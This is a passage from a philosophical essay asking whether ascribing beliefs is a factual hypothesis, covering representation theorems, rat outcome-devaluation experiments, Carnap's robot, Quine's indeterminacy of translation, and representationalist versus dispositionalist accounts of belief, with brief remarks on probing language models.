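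A person with any credence c between 0 and 1 will bet as Pia does if money is worth 2(1 − c)/c times as much to them when A is true as when it is false. At a credence of 0.9, the factor is 2/9. Watching how people respond to news doesn't help identify their credences either, because a report that triples Ann's odds on the closure also triples Pia's, and their bets still match.

Bob can tell them apart by using a different prize. If a concert ticket is worth the same to each woman whether or not the firm closes, Ann will be indifferent between winning it if the firm closes and winning it on a coin toss, while Pia will prefer to bet on the closure. But Bob then has to assume that the concert's value does not depend on whether the firm closes. If everything Ann cares about mattered twice as much to her in the event of a closure, no choice of prize would reveal it.

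### Do the numbers describe what people believe?

Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) raised a different problem by changing the rule that combines belief with desire. We can redescribe someone who maximises expected utility by replacing each of their credences p with b = 9p + 1, a number from 1 to 10. A credence of 0.75 in rain becomes 7.75, and the credence of 0.25 in no rain becomes 3.25. These add up to 11, although certainty gets only 10, so the new numbers break the laws of probability. But if the person weights each utility by b − 1 instead of p, they make exactly the same choices as before, so their choices alone don't show that they have credences that obey the laws of probability.

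Zynda's b is a simple rescaling of p, so it is convincing to reply that the two differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Elliott's draft *realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two such descriptions are different psychological models and when they are two notations for the same one. The reply doesn't help with Ann and Pia, who really disagree, since Pia thinks a closure twice as likely as not and Ann thinks it no more likely than a coin landing heads.

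Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object to any use of representation theorems to attribute beliefs. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes that one plan would endanger Irene Adler, and wants her in danger, but still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences because it derives them from his preferences.

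Meacham and Weisberg reply that anyone who says no mind could work like that is adding an assumption about how beliefs and desires produce preferences. If that assumption is empirical, there is a lot of evidence against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have also found that people regularly violate the axioms, including the one that requires preferences to be transitive. Defining a person's credences as whatever the theorem assigns would leave most of us with no credences, because the theorem assigns nothing to people who violate the axioms. The defined term might also have little to do with what Bob means when he says that Ann is fairly confident of rain.

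The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* defends the theorems by inference to the best explanation. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the best explanation seems to be that they have the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns. This defence is reasonable, but it treats choices as evidence of credence, not as what credence consists in. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence and utility as theoretical notions drawn from everyday talk of confidence and desire, and to let psychologists find out how they behave. That is close to Carnap's view of belief. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also wants to start from credences and work towards choices. By 1929, in a note called *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had stopped reading subjective probability as a psychological quantity and instead treated it as a condition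 of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

### Belief and desire in rats

The same problem arises when psychologists study animals, which cannot report what they think. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it wants food and believes that pressing brings it. Alternatively, it may press out of habit. On this explanation, each piece of food it received in training strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so the rat now presses when it sees the lever, without representing the food. Both explanations predict that a trained rat will press.

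In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 demand that psychologists explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action results from the two interacting rationally. The belief is about what the action brings about, and the desire is for that result. An experimenter can test for the desire by making the result less attractive, and for the belief by changing what the action brings about.

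Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), did the first of these. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the food was sucrose pellets, which the experimenters then paired with lithium chloride, a compound that makes rats ill, so that the rats developed an aversion to the pellets. Control rats also became ill, but their illness was not paired with the pellets. Finally, the experimenters gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food when they pressed it.

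The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the controls. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. General sickness doesn't explain the difference either, because the control rats had been ill too. The rats seem to have combined what they learned at the lever, that pressing brings pellets, with what they learned later, that pellets are nasty. A simple habit of pressing contains no information about pellets, so an aversion to them would not weaken it.

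Researchers still use this design. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice worked for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they worked for than after filling up on the other.

Habit remains a serious rival explanation, because more training can change the result. Adams found in 1982 that rats became less sensitive to devaluation after much more practice, so the same movement may need different explanations at different stages of training. This finding is less secure than the original effect. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that it has not always replicated in animals, and found no effect of repetition in people. The conditions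 that produce habits are also unclear. Dickinson had proposed that animals act for a goal when they experience a strong correlation between how fast they respond and how much reward they get. Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied this correlation, but their rats remained sensitive to devaluation regardless.

A rat that goes on pressing may also seem to act from habit only because the experimenter was wrong about what it wanted. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experimenter who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. If their pressing doesn't change, it looks like a habit. But the switch affects pressing only if the rats have previously tried both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. *Animal emotion* describes a similar result from Balleine in 1992. Rats that learned to press for a new food when they were not hungry pressed more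 when hungry only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Apparently, they had to learn that food is better when they are hungry.

The same doubt affects recent experiments on people. According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), some apparent habits may be artefacts of devaluation procedures that did not work properly. If participants still want the reward, their continued responding is not evidence of habit.

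Experimenters can test for the belief without relying on desire. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), people learned that pressing a key made a reward more likely. The experimenters then made pressing reduce the chance of a reward. Participants with three days of extra training cut back on pressing as much as those with less, so their behaviour still depended on what pressing did.

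Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed a test of this kind. It pecked at a small visual signal that had always come before food, and the experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in such a situation may still get food often enough to go on believing that its action works. But the food that revived this pigeon's pecking came on trials when it had not pecked, which should have weakened any belief that pecking brings food. This is good evidence that the pigeon was not acting on that belief.

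Rats that pass the tests may still lack beliefs in the full human sense. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, write more cautiously of "belief-like" and "desire-like" representations. The devaluation results also don't show exactly what a rat believes. It might expect sucrose pellets or only a certain sweet taste, and distinguishing the two would require further experiments with other foods that share the taste.

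### What makes an ascription refutable in practice

Allen and Bekoff objected to the two criteria partly on Duhem's grounds, since no experiment can test a belief ascription without relying on other assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, and say that they never meant their criteria to provide a decisive test. An experiment can still be informative if the researcher tests the other assumptions too. The experimenters who worked with mice measured how much the animals drank before each test, and found no difference that could explain the result. Balleine's explanation for why hunger made no difference was also testable, since it implied that rats that had eaten the food while hungry would behave differently, and they did. Bob can likewise find out whether Ann likes getting wet before he checks whether she has her umbrella. If he decides that she must like it only after his prediction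 fails, and never checks, he has learned very little about what she believes.

A single episode is also a poor test. Bennett argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) that we cannot interpret one-off behaviour, and should explain an animal's behaviour by a belief only when the animal behaves that way across a class of circumstances that fits the belief. Suppose Ann takes in the washing, shuts the skylight, cancels a picnic and orders a taxi for a short walk. If each act is eight times as likely if she expects rain as if she doesn't, and the acts are otherwise independent, together they multiply the odds that she expects rain by 8⁴, or 4,096. Anyone who still thinks she expects a dry day needs a separate explanation for each act. If one explanation covers all four, such as that her mother told her to prepare for rain, the acts together are little more evidence than one alone,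 and Bob should look for behaviour her mother didn't influence. Researchers who look for a single underlying state behind a language model's answers to many different questions rely on the same reasoning.

None of this works if Bob may attribute any desires he likes to Ann, because he could then credit her with almost any belief. Heyes and Dickinson remark that people are already tempted to explain why sunflowers turn towards the light in this way, and conclude that a realist about beliefs has to specify when such an explanation would be unacceptable. In everyday life, we assume that people's desires are fairly stable and much like other people's, and that people believe what they have had evidence for. Bob can check these assumptions against Ann's behaviour on other occasions, but each check relies on further assumptions about her. Quine argued that even all the possible evidence of this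 kind would fit incompatible accounts, and that no fact would make one of them correct.

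## Is there any fact for the hypothesis to be right or wrong about?

Quine first raised this doubt about dictionaries. In 1953 he compared a lexicographer to someone estimating Hercules's size from his foot. That person may be wrong, but Hercules did have a size. Until somebody defines what it is for two expressions to mean the same, Quine wrote, "we have nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about." Carnap quoted the passage in "Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages" (1955) and set out to answer it.

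Quine's claim is stronger than underdetermination, which allows that there may be a fact Bob doesn't know. He claims indeterminacy, which means that no fact decides between the hypotheses.

Dictionaries matter to ascribing beliefs because anyone who ascribes a belief has to put it into words. When Karl, who speaks only German, says "Da ist ein Pferd", Bob looks up "Pferd" and reports that Karl believes there is a horse there. With a different dictionary, Bob would have ascribed a different belief. If neither dictionary is correct, it is hard to see what could make one ascription true and the other false.

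### Two entries for "Pferd"

Carnap imagined a linguist who knows no German at first and studies how Karl speaks. She can find the extension of his word "Hund", the set of things it applies to, by testing what he will call "Hund". He accepts some things, rejects others, and won't say either way about the rest. The size of this last group shows how vague the word is. She may be wrong, because Karl sometimes makes mistakes and she has to generalise to things she hasn't tested. But Carnap pointed out that every empirical concept carries these risks, and that Quine himself did not object to extensions.

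The intension is harder to find, since many different conditions can pick out the same things. Suppose two linguists agree about every object in the world to which Karl would apply "Pferd". One writes in her dictionary

Pferd: horse,

and the other writes

Pferd: horse or unicorn.

There are no unicorns, so the linguists cannot check which of them is right by examining one. According to the view Carnap attributed to Quine, they are then free to choose whichever entry they find simpler.

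Carnap answered that the linguist can ask Karl about possible animals as well as actual ones, without claiming that the possible ones exist. She can describe in German an animal like a horse but with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, point to a horse and describe the change, or show Karl a picture. Then she asks whether he would call such a thing a "Pferd". A yes supports "horse or unicorn", and a no supports "horse".

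This is why Carnap called a dictionary entry an empirical hypothesis. The two entries lead to different predictions about what Karl will say, and the linguist knows how to bring about an observation that would distinguish them. In Carnap's 1936 terms, the entries are testable and not merely confirmable.

Carnap's other example was a dictionary that translates "Einhorn" as "goblin" and "Kobold" as "unicorn". Neither creature exists, so all four words have the same extension, and the swapped entries are as good as the usual ones if only extensions count. Carnap doubted that any linguist would accept the swapped entries, or that they would satisfy someone who had picked up both languages in daily life, without lessons or dictionaries.

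One might object that ordinary people refuse to answer questions about things that don't exist. Carnap replied that people answer such questions whenever they discuss alternative plans, dreams or fairy tales. If Karl were unusually literal-minded, the linguist could lie and say she had seen a unicorn.

Sometimes Karl has no answer. The linguist can ask whether "Mensch" (human being) applies to a creature halfway between a man and a hawk, but hardly any living animal is a borderline case, so Karl has probably never had a reason to decide. Carnap concluded that Karl does not completely understand his own word. Carnap thus accepted that some questions about meaning have no answer, but he thought the linguist could discover which ones. Scientists can also reduce the number of such questions by making decisions, as chemists did when they defined water as H₂O.

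### Two ways to find a disposition

Carnap treated knowing a language as having a system of dispositions to respond to words, and he thought there were two ways to find out whether something has a disposition. His example was a car's ability to reach a certain acceleration on a level road at ten miles an hour. We can drive the car and measure its acceleration, which Carnap called the behavioristic method. We can also study the engine and calculate the acceleration from the laws of physics, which he called structure analysis.

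With people, only the behavioural method was practicable in 1955, because nobody knew enough about the nervous system to calculate what Karl would say. Carnap therefore replaced him with a robot whose blueprint the investigator has. The robot has three input organs:

- Organ A looks at an object.
- Organ B receives a description of a kind of object in the robot's own language, for example as holes in a card.
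- Organ C receives a predicate.

The investigator uses either A or B. Combined with C, this forms the question of whether the predicate applies to the object in view, or to anything that fits the description. The robot can answer yes or no, or abstain if what it has seen or read isn't enough to decide.

An investigator who uses the behavioural method shows the robot objects at A until she can tentatively interpret some of its words. She then uses those words to write descriptions for B, leaving out the predicate she is asking about. This lets her ask about unicorns without having one to show.

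With structure analysis, the investigator can work from the robot's blueprint without asking it anything. Suppose she calculates that, with the predicate "Q" at C, the robot says yes if and only if the object at A has a property F₁, and no if and only if it has a property F₂. The boundary of the intension of "Q" then lies between F₁ and F₂. If "Q" is a colour word, F₁ might be reflecting mainly light with a wavelength above 640 nanometres, and F₂ reflecting mainly light below 600. The robot abstains in between, so she has located the boundary to within 40 nanometres. She makes similar calculations for descriptions at B. If the robot says yes to "P" exactly when the description logically implies G₁, and no exactly when it implies G₂, the boundary for "P" lies between G₁ and G₂.

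The investigator can also calculate what the robot would say if it saw something nobody can present, such as a unicorn, because nothing in the robot's machinery depends on whether unicorns exist. Carnap used liquid iron to explain one complication. Iron is solid at 60 °F by a law of nature, and the investigator relies on this law in her calculations, since the robot would not work if its iron cogwheels melted. If she assumes that liquid iron at 60 °F is in front of organ A, she contradicts one of her own premises. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so she could derive both that the robot says yes and that it says no.

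She can avoid this by using organ B. She then assumes that someone inserts a card with the description "liquid iron body with the temperature of 60 °F". The card is an ordinary object and breaks no law. The robot draws only logical conclusions from the description, and the law about iron is not among its premises, so it doesn't reach a contradiction either. If the calculation shows that the robot answers yes to the predicate "R", then "R" applies to liquid iron at 60 °F, even though no such iron can exist.

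Carnap thought structure analysis was the more powerful method because it can yield a general answer and, in favourable cases, a complete one. An investigator who asks questions gets one response at a time and has to guess how the robot would answer the questions she didn't ask. Carnap also thought that the robot example removed a common suspicion about meaning, because if a machine's words can have intensions, the notion of intension doesn't depend on private mental images.

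Allen, in *Carnap’s Robot Redux*, replaces Carnap's robot with a language model. The prompt contains a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model classifies the individual as falling under the concept or not. Allen proposes comparing the answers with the facts in an online knowledge base, to see what a new definition would include. This is the behavioural method, although a model's developers have its blueprint. The set-up differs from Carnap's, in which the robot receives only the predicate and the investigator has to find out the condition for applying it.

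### From words to beliefs

Carnap applied both methods to the meanings of words, and extending them to belief takes a further step. His robot has no opinions about iron that could affect its answers. A person who reads the same card may say no because they are sure no such thing exists, and the investigator then has to separate what they believe from what they mean, as with Karl and the fox. Suppose an engineer builds a second robot that works like the first but reverses every answer before giving it. The investigator can calculate what each robot will say, but to conclude that the two robots believe the same things and that one of them lies, she needs a theory of how beliefs lead to answers. Carnap had accepted by then that belief is a theoretical construct, but the 1955 paper contains no rules for linking a robot's parts to its beliefs.

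Intensions are also too coarse to distinguish some beliefs. According to the 1955 paper, two expressions are synonymous if they have the same intension, and a sentence is analytic, or true by its meaning alone, if it holds in every possible case. So all analytic sentences would be synonymous, including "12 > 5" and "3 × 4 > 5", which Carnap had distinguished in *Meaning and Necessity* by requiring intensional isomorphism. But *Carnap's Semantics in Retrospect* finds that he had not analysed intensions far enough in that book to treat belief sentences convincingly.

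### Gavagai

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine restated his doubt in a form that is harder to answer. He asked what a linguist could discover about a completely unknown language without an interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a possible translation. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether he agrees.

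She first has to recognise agreement. Suppose he replies "Evet" or "Yok", and she doesn't know which means yes. She can repeat his own statements back to him. If he usually replies "Evet", that is probably his word for yes.

She can then collect evidence about what Quine called the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree to the sentence and those that would prompt him to disagree. A stimulation is a pattern of light on the eyes, or a similar effect on the other senses. It prompts agreement if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation, but would change his answer to yes after receiving this one. Quine chose stimulations instead of rabbits because a good imitation of a rabbit would prompt the same answer. This also deals with Chisholm's fox, since Karl says "yes" because of how the animal looks, whatever it is.

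Quine remarked that stimulus meanings distinguish "unicorn" from "goblin", because some sights would prompt a person to agree to one but not the other. The two entries for "Pferd" differ by the same test. Quine had therefore accepted much of what Carnap wanted to show. But Carnap's linguist describes the unicorn to Karl in German, so she must already understand a good deal of German. She tests one entry by relying on the others, whereas Quine wanted to know what makes the dictionary as a whole correct.

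"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" might have the same stimulus meaning even if the word "gavagai" doesn't apply to rabbits. It might apply to rabbit stages, which are short segments of a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. It might also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Pointing doesn't settle which, because whoever points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and to one of its parts.

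The linguist could ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she first has to decide which of his expressions means "the same". Two translators can make this decision differently, and each can adjust the rest of the translation to fit:

| The linguist points to | The speaker's answer | First translation of her question | Second translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rabbit | yes | Is that a rabbit? | Is that a rabbit stage? |
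| a rabbit at noon, and the same rabbit at one o'clock | yes | Are these the same rabbit? | Are these stages of the same animal? |
| two rabbits side by side | no | Are these the same rabbit? | Are these stages of the same animal? |

Both translators predict every answer. Most linguists would prefer the first translation, because a short word is more likely to stand for a whole animal than for a stage or part of one. Quine accepted this as a working rule but denied that it was a law about how people speak. One could reply that it is at least a psychological hypothesis, since psychologists can test whether people learning a new word tend to apply it to whole objects. If everyone does, that is some evidence about this speaker too.

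Quine called the translator's guesses about individual words and constructions analytical hypotheses. The evidence requires them to give the right results for sentences that people use to report what is in front of them, for words such as "not" and "and", and, as far as possible, for sentences that everyone accepts whatever happens. Many other sentences, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", have no direct connection with what people observe. Quine claimed that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would say in any situation and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. One manual might even translate a sentence as something true and the other as something false. The question of which manual was right would then have no answer.

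### Is there an example for whole sentences?

In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine explained that "gavagai" doesn't illustrate this stronger claim. The example shows only that we can interpret the words within a sentence differently without changing the translation of the whole. The whole sentence "Gavagai" firmly translates as "Lo, a rabbit". So when the linguist reports that the speaker believes there is a rabbit there, the example gives us little reason to doubt her, unless she insists that the belief is about a rabbit rather than a rabbit stage.

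The stronger claim requires manuals that translate whole sentences differently, with the differences offset only by how they translate other sentences. Quine had no real example, and he didn't expect anyone to translate an unknown language from scratch twice. He cited an artificial example by Levy, based on measurement in unusual geometries. The general idea is familiar from physics, where the same measurements may fit either a curved space with rigid rulers or a flat space in which rulers stretch and shrink. If a people had such a physics, one translator might report that they believe space is curved, and another that they believe it is flat.

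Quine also mentioned a more sweeping example by Massey, which exchanges affirmation with negation, "and" with "or", and "all" with "some", so that every sentence gets the opposite of its usual translation. To make this fit, the translator has to assume that people deny the sentences they volunteer, which Quine thought arbitrary. The new translation also makes little difference to belief, because a person who denies that it will not rain has, in effect, the same belief as one who affirms that it will.

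### The double standard

Quine applied his conclusion to belief in 1960. We can't fix what "gavagai" refers to by stipulating that it means "rabbit" if the speaker is disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits, because whether he believes they are rabbits or rabbit stages is the question we began with. Quine agreed with Brentano and Chisholm that we can't explain words such as "believe" without using other words of the same kind. Brentano had inferred from this that the study of the mind needs its own science, whereas Quine inferred that such a science would have nothing to study.

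Quine had claimed that two translators could agree on everything anyone was disposed to say and differ only in their translations. The philosopher Robert Kirk later pointed out that they would also disagree, in plain English, about what the speaker had said. Quine accepted this in his *Replies* (1968) and followed Gilbert Harman in extending it to belief. Harman and Quine held that we can ascribe beliefs to speakers of another language only relative to a choice of translation manual.

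*Word and Object* separately objects that the truth of a belief report can vary with the reporter's purposes. When Bob quotes Ann's exact words, he reports a noise she made, as he might report a bird call. When he says what she believes, he imagines himself in her position and expresses her state of mind in his own words. How far his words may depart from hers depends on why he is telling us. If Ann expects the commissioner to resign, and Bob says she believes that "that scoundrel" will resign, he may or may not have misreported her. Quine thought that in many cases we could not say whether an ascription was true, even if we knew all the circumstances.

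This conflicts with the factual-hypothesis thesis, on which the truth of Bob's sentence can't depend on his purposes, but the conflict is not very serious. Whether Ann is tall also depends on whom we compare her with, but once we have settled that, the answer depends on her height. Bob's first sentence likewise left open whether he was reporting Ann's opinion of the commissioner or only her expectation that a certain man will resign. He can make clear which he means, and doing so doesn't change the facts about Ann.

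Quine made an exception for simple cases. We can take "He believes there is a rabbit there" to mean that the person has just had a stimulation that would prompt us to agree to "There's a rabbit", and that he knows how to use a sentence with the same stimulus meaning. If we require only an ability to tell rabbits from other things, we can even say it of a dog. Quine thought much of our talk about beliefs was empirical in this way.

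He recommended a double standard. When we describe the "true and ultimate structure of reality", we should mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms. In daily life we may go on talking about beliefs, as Bob does when he asks whether Ann expects rain. He did not think we could do without such talk in practice, and by 1990 he was calling it indispensable to the social sciences as well.

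### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary underdetermination. Physicists' theories also go beyond their data, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. As Chomsky read him, Quine accepted this in physics but ruled that linguists were "not permitted to have a 'tentative theory'". In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1969), Chomsky added that dispositions to respond are themselves something we postulate from evidence, just as linguists postulate a grammar. Nobody has observed all of Karl's dispositions. If a hypothesis about them can still be right or wrong, then going beyond the observations doesn't prevent a hypothesis about grammar or meaning from being right or wrong.

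Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. He agreed that translation and physics are alike in that all possible observations would fit more than one theory. But if we accepted our current physics as true and knew every truth about nature, past and future, including those nobody could observe, rival theories about electrons would be ruled out. Quine claimed that two translators could agree on all these truths and still give incompatible translations. He therefore called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

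Harman had illustrated this kind of indeterminacy with numbers. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in different ways. One way is to let each number be the set whose only member is the number before it, which gives

1 = {0}, 2 = {1}, 3 = {2}.

Another is to let each number be the set of all the smaller ones, so that

1 = {0}, 2 = {0, 1}, 3 = {0, 1, 2}.

Ordinary arithmetic is the same on both definitions of numbers as sets. But 1 is a member of 3 only on the second, and it would be odd to look for evidence about which definition is correct. Quine thought the comparison with belief attribution useful but limited, because "1 is a member of 3" had no clear truth value before anyone defined numbers as sets. "Karl believes there is a horse there" seems to have one already.

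Quine's reply explains what indeterminacy would be, but it doesn't establish that translation or belief is indeterminate. Whether all the truths about nature settle what Karl believes depends on what we count among them. If they include psychological truths about what people believe, they settle it trivially. If they are only truths about particles, Quine needs a reason to think that two incompatible accounts of Karl's beliefs would fit them equally well. His reason in *Word and Object* is that people learn a language from one another's observable behaviour, so there can be no more to meaning than that behaviour shows.

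According to Decock (2010), in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*, many philosophers complain that the thought experiment rests on an obsolete behaviourism. The premise is fairly plausible for the meanings of words in a shared language. If no learner could pick up a difference, it is hard to see how it could be part of what everyone means by a word. The premise is much less plausible for belief, because people don't learn to have beliefs by matching their neighbours. Ann may have an opinion about the weather that nobody taught her and that she never expresses.

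### Would knowing the structure satisfy Quine?

Structure analysis, as Carnap described it, would not have changed Quine's mind. Carnap's investigator uses the blueprint to calculate the robot's responses, but Quine already allowed his translators to know how speakers would respond to every possible stimulation. If two translation manuals fit all those responses, they still fit when the responses are calculated from a blueprint instead of observed.

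The blueprint could also show how the robot arrives at its answers. One robot might open a single file for each rabbit it sees and update the file as the animal moves. Another might open a new file at every moment and link all the files that come from one animal. Both could give the same answers to every question about rabbits, yet it would be natural to say that the first represents rabbits and the second represents rabbit stages. A robot's internal structure would then be evidence for one translation over the other, even though its answers are not.

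Quine considered a similar proposal about bilinguals, that a sentence and its correct translation correspond to the same condition in the bilingual's brain. He was willing to grant this, but answered that a second bilingual could match the sentences differently while speaking each language just as the first does. He compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed to the same shape, although their branches grow quite differently inside.

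This is a good reason to leave the wiring of individual brains out of the meaning of a shared word. But it doesn't follow that there is no fact about what each bilingual believes. If the two bilinguals differ as the two robots do, they may have different beliefs that their speech does not reveal. Quine's example would then be one in which behaviour underdetermines belief and the fact is inside the head.

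Quine's own account of dispositions makes this response harder to reject. He observed that people called sugar soluble long before they knew any chemistry, because they assumed that some hidden trait of the substance made it dissolve. Chemists later identified that trait. Quine considered talk of a disposition more respectable the more confidently we can connect it with a physical structure. He also told Harman that beliefs should have the status of hypothetical states of the nervous system, which is what a defender of the factual-hypothesis thesis would want to say. Even by Quine's standards, then, discovering the structure behind Ann's expectation of rain would count in favour of talking about that expectation.

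Quine continued to doubt that the same belief has the same structure in different people. In *Pursuit of Truth* he wrote that each instance of a belief in a single person is something physical. Ann's belief that it will rain depends on some state of her brain, and so does Pia's. But their brains differ, and there may be no neurological description that fits everyone who expects rain and nobody else. We group these people together by imagining ourselves in their place and finding that we would say "It will rain". Quine followed Donald Davidson in holding that this way of grouping physical states is irreducibly mental. He did not deny that Ann is in some state that could make Bob's ascription true.

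A researcher who had found the state in Ann's brain would still have to explain why "it will rain" describes it better than "the ground will get wet". The evidence would include what causes the state, what Ann infers from it and what it leads her to do. If seeing clouds causes the state but seeing someone with a hose doesn't, "it will rain" is the better description. If two descriptions fitted all such evidence equally well but differed on what she expects, Quine would be right about that belief. Nobody has produced such a pair for an ordinary expectation of rain, so his argument gives us little reason to doubt that Bob's hypothesis is right or wrong. The argument is stronger for highly theoretical beliefs, such as those about the geometry of space, where most of the evidence about what someone believes comes from how we translate their other sentences.

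For language models, the closest equivalent to Carnap's structure analysis is looking for beliefs in the activations. Researchers can do this with probes, for example, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property such as the truth of a sentence. Quine's bushes are less of a problem between copies of one model, because the copies have exactly the same weights. They are a problem again between different models, which may give the same answers but arrive at them in different ways. Even with a single model, someone has to decide which English sentence describes the state they have found.

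## Could ascribing a belief be something other than reporting a hidden state?

Suppose a researcher found a state in Ann's brain that dark clouds cause but a neighbour's hose doesn't, and that makes her fetch her umbrella. Philosophers disagree about what Bob was describing when he said "Ann believes it will rain". Some think he was talking about that state all along. Others think he was talking about how Ann is inclined to act and feel, which the state only explains. A few think he wasn't describing Ann at all. The answer affects what could show that Bob is wrong.

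### A stored representation

Representationalists hold that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, thought these states were sentences in a "language of thought" common to all humans. The encyclopedia compares this to a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning the chemical formula for water is H₂O. When someone asks what water is made of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to answer.

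Ann's representation of rain counts as a belief only if she is ready to draw conclusions from it and rely on it when she makes plans, since she could also represent rain because she wants it or is imagining it. Bob's hypothesis is that something in Ann represents that it will rain, and that she uses that representation in reasoning and planning. If either part is false, the ascription is false, however Ann behaves.

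Fodor argued for inner sentences on the ground that anyone who can believe that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also believe that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. This is easy to explain if the two beliefs consist of the same parts in a different order. But you can rearrange the parts of a map too, and other philosophers, including David Lewis, have proposed that beliefs are more like maps. If you move a mountain north on a map, you change its distance from everything else at once, whereas changing one sentence leaves the others as they were. Maps are still representations, so evidence against inner sentences is not always evidence against inner representations.

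In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) appeal to experiments, including one from 1956 in which some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs from a deck of cards, and others had to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts. The correct piles are identical, but the first group was much faster and made fewer mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that the second group's belief about the task contained two negations, so they had to translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart" before they could act. This is good evidence that people hold instructions in a particular form, but weaker evidence about a belief like Ann's, which she didn't get from an experimenter's wording.

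The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalists have trouble specifying which representation causes an action. When Ann takes her umbrella, the cause could be "it will rain", "it will rain this afternoon", "there will be rain or sleet in town", or several of these together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat a similar puzzle as an experimental question. If someone has stored "there are eight planets" but has to infer "there are fewer than 127 planets", they should take longer to agree to the second. Timings are only a rough guide, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit, since recalling an old password can take longer than making an easy inference. Timings would probably not distinguish between Ann's three candidates. But if her behaviour never required a choice between them, a representationalist could say that her representation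 is less specific than our sentences.

### A pattern of responses

The encyclopedia describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what is inside his head. But a representationalist has to say we would be wrong if he turned out to have no suitable representations.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak, and perhaps feel and reason, in the ways typical of that belief. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* includes three kinds of disposition. If Ann believes it will rain, she is disposed to take in the washing (behaviour), feel surprised by a clear sky (experience), and conclude that the match will be off (reasoning), provided nothing interferes. Schwitzgebel compares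 beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, so anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted with a different brain.

Bob's evidence is then a sample of the pattern he is hypothesising, whereas a representationalist would treat it as an effect of a hidden state. His sentence is still a hypothesis because he has seen only a few of the responses it covers, just as calling someone an extravert after one lively evening would be a hypothesis.

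Chisholm's objection to behavioural definitions does not refute Schwitzgebel's version, because Schwitzgebel includes other mental states in his description of the pattern. He can say that Ann will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. But this means he has not done what many earlier dispositionalists wanted to do, which was to explain belief in purely physical terms.

Some people match the pattern only in part. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a mother who insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes and is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. Another is a driver who reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, sets off towards it anyway, and remembers the email only as he gets near. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing. He thinks neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether the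 driver believes, as he sets off, that the bridge is closed, and that once we have described what the driver is and isn't disposed to do, there is nothing more to find out.

This conflicts with the claim that every ascription is true or false, but the same problem arises with other vague words. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but "he is bald" is still a factual claim that a photograph can refute.

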